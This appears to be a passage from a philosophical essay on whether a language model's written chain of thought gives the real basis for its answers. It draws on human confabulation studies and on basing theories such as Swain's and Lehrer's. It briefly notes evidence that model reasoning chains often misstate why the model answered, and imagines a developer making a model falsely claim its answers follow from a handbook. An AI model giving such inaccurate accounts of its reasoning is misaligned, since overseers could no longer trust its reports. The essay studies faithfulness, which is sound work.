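Studies of people suggest that such reports shouldn't be accepted just because they sound right. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to choose the pair on the far right, but none gave its position as a reason. In research on choice blindness, which Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues began in 2005, participants choose the more attractive of two photographed faces. The experimenter then secretly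 hands them the other photograph and asks why they chose it. Most don't notice the switch, and they explain why they preferred the face they rejected. If someone cites earrings that only the rejected face had, the earrings can't have been the reason for the original choice.

The results show that someone can sincerely offer a plausible reason that had nothing to do with their choice. They don't show that reports of a calculation are usually false, because these people were explaining preferences for which they had little to go on. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes a similar point about models. It compares a chain of thought to thinking out loud, in which spoken steps feed back into the reasoning, but cites evidence that these chains often contain false claims about why a model gave its answer.

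Even if the written sentences accurately report the model's reasoning, the model did not infer D from them, just as a committee does not reach its decision by means of the minutes that record its arguments. The model may still have inferred D from the premises that the sentences state, and someone who wants to know whether it followed that argument may not care whether it did so in writing. Boghossian would not accept even this, because he excludes machines from the kind of inference that interests him, on the grounds that we do not hold them responsible for how they reason.

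### Reasons that would have been enough

In the Mozart example, suppose that the model recalls the age of 35 directly from memory, although its chain contains a correct subtraction. The subtraction is now the backup, but Marshall Swain's counterfactual theory would still count it among the reasons the answer is based on.

Swain calls such a reason a pseudo-overdeterminant, because only one of the two possible causes acts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Swain defines it as a reason that did not cause the belief but would have caused it if the actual causes had been missing and the reason and the belief had both still been present.

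Swain means this as a theory of basing, and as such it has some appeal, since a person who holds a good reason in reserve seems better placed than one who has only a prejudice. As a theory of causation it would be absurd, because it would make the second assassin, who never fired, responsible for the dictator's death.

In Joseph Tolliver's counterexample, a physics student measures a pendulum's length and calculates its period, the time it takes to complete a swing. Her belief about the period rests on her belief about the length. But she also knows how to calculate length from period, so if she had held both beliefs and had never measured the length, her belief about the period would have supported her belief about the length. Swain's theory therefore seems to make each belief a basis for the other.

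The television problem allows the same reversal. After finding 7.2%, the model might divide it by 30% and recover the 24% given in the question. If the question had omitted that figure, the division could have supplied it. Nobody would conclude that the model accepted 24% because of the division, since it had read the figure in the question. One could try to save Swain's theory by excluding situations that require the thinker to make an extra inference, but it is hard to do that without also excluding some ordinary backups.

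The juror is a more serious problem for Swain's theory. Suppose she convicts out of dislike, but would have found the fingerprints convincing if she had felt nothing about the defendant. On Swain's theory, her belief in his guilt still rests on the fingerprints. This removes the difference between her and a juror whom the fingerprints actually persuaded, which the word "rationalisation" is supposed to mark.

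Swain's condition is fairly easy to turn into an experiment. Experimenters block the route the model used, for example by disrupting its recall of Mozart's age, and keep the subtraction in the chain. They then test whether the answer depends on the subtraction in the runs that still end in 35. The sufficiency half of the True-Thinking Score is similar, since it measures a step's effect after experimenters corrupt the earlier steps, although Zhao and colleagues do not connect it with theories of basing.

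A capable model would probably pass this test with almost any clear and correct argument, including one that a different model wrote. Passing therefore shows that the model can use the step, but is poor evidence that the step influenced the original answer.

### Seeing that an argument is sound

The most radical defence of steps that change nothing gives up the causal requirement altogether. In Keith Lehrer's 1971 example, a lawyer defends a man accused of eight murders. The evidence points to his client for the first seven, and everyone assumes that he committed the eighth as well. The lawyer has absolute faith in tarot cards, and a tarot reading convinces him that his client did not commit the eighth murder. He then goes through the evidence again and finds a complicated but valid argument for the same conclusion.

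The lawyer understands the argument, but it does not influence his belief. The murders are so horrible that he badly wants the killer of all eight victims to have been found, and only his faith in the cards is strong enough to overcome that wish. Lehrer holds that the argument still gives him knowledge. If he is right, and if knowledge requires a belief to rest on a good reason, then the lawyer's belief rests on an argument that neither produced nor sustains it.

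Swain developed his theory partly to deal with this case. He argues that if the lawyer had believed in his client's innocence without the cards, he must have lacked the wish to see him guilty, since that wish would have prevented the belief. Without the wish, the argument would have caused the belief. Doxastic theories give a more direct explanation, that the lawyer's belief rests on the argument because he believes the argument supports it. Tolliver adds a condition about the direction of support to avoid a problem raised by his own pendulum example.

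Many philosophers reject Lehrer's verdict. Alvin Goldman said that the more clearly he imagined the lawyer believing solely because of the cards, the less it seemed that the lawyer knew anything. One critic doubts that the case is possible, because someone who accepts the premises and sees that they prove innocence, yet feels no inclination to believe it, has not really understood the proof. On a more realistic reading, the lawyer is in denial. The argument does convince him, but his emotions suppress the belief until the cards allow him to admit it. The argument is then a cause of his belief, so the example is not a problem for causal theories.

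Believing that a reason is good also doesn't seem to be enough to base a belief on it. In another example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ezekiel belongs to a cult and accepts whatever its leader tells him, including that his belief in God is a good reason for everything else he believes. But this doesn't make his belief in God the basis for his belief about the weather. Similarly, a developer could instruct a model to state that all its answers follow from the company handbook, even if they aren't based on it.

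Keith Korcz's causal-doxastic theory excludes Ezekiel but can include the lawyer. It requires the person's awareness that the reason supports the belief to come from the reason and the belief themselves. The lawyer meets this requirement because he worked through the argument, while Ezekiel only has his leader's word. Critics object that the theory treats two quite different relations as one. Ru Ye instead requires both together, so the reason must cause the belief, and must do so because the person believes that it supports the conclusion. On Ye's theory, the lawyer's belief rests only on the cards.

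Since the steps by assumption have no effect on the model's answer, the relevant test is whether the model can judge if steps support a conclusion. The experimenter asks the model whether a set of steps supports D, then changes the steps so that they no longer support D. The model should then say that they don't. It should also reject bad arguments for answers it accepts and recognise valid arguments for answers it rejects, because a model that approves of any argument ending in D is only agreeing with the conclusion.

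A model that passed would have shown that it can tell what supports what, which is a considerable part of reasoning. Lehrer's lawyer also reasoned when he worked through the evidence, but it is doubtful whether he believes in his client's innocence because of that reasoning. Similarly, a model's ability to recognise a good argument does not settle whether it gives its answer because of that argument.

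### One idle step, or an idle chain

The strength of these defences depends on how often such steps would also change nothing in other cases. A step may make no difference to one answer because the model had another way of reaching it, but the same kind of step might decide the answer to a harder question or one with less familiar figures. Kang, Deng and colleagues studied checks like this, where the same procedure that leaves one right answer unchanged sometimes corrects a wrong one.

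A step could also have no effect in any test, so that the answer stays the same when experimenters delete or corrupt the step, put pressure on the answer, or block every other route to it. Such a step is not a working check, a sustaining reason or one of Swain's reserves, which would each have an effect under some conditions. It might still accurately report an internal inference, or be part of an argument that the model correctly identifies as sound, but neither would make the answer an inference from the written step.

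The surrounding steps also matter. A proof with a superfluous lemma is still a proof, and its author inferred the theorem from the other lines. Zhao and colleagues found that steps that affect the answer are often interleaved with steps that don't, so one step without an effect reveals little about the rest of the chain. Such a step may also help a reader, as a reminder or example can, without supporting the conclusion.

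If no step in the chain contributed to the answer, the model cannot have inferred the answer from any of them. To test this, the experimenter has to replace all the steps together, because redundant steps hide one another's effects when they are replaced one at a time. Even if the answer stays the same, the model may have used the chain in the original run, and only evidence about how it reached the answer in that run can rule this out.
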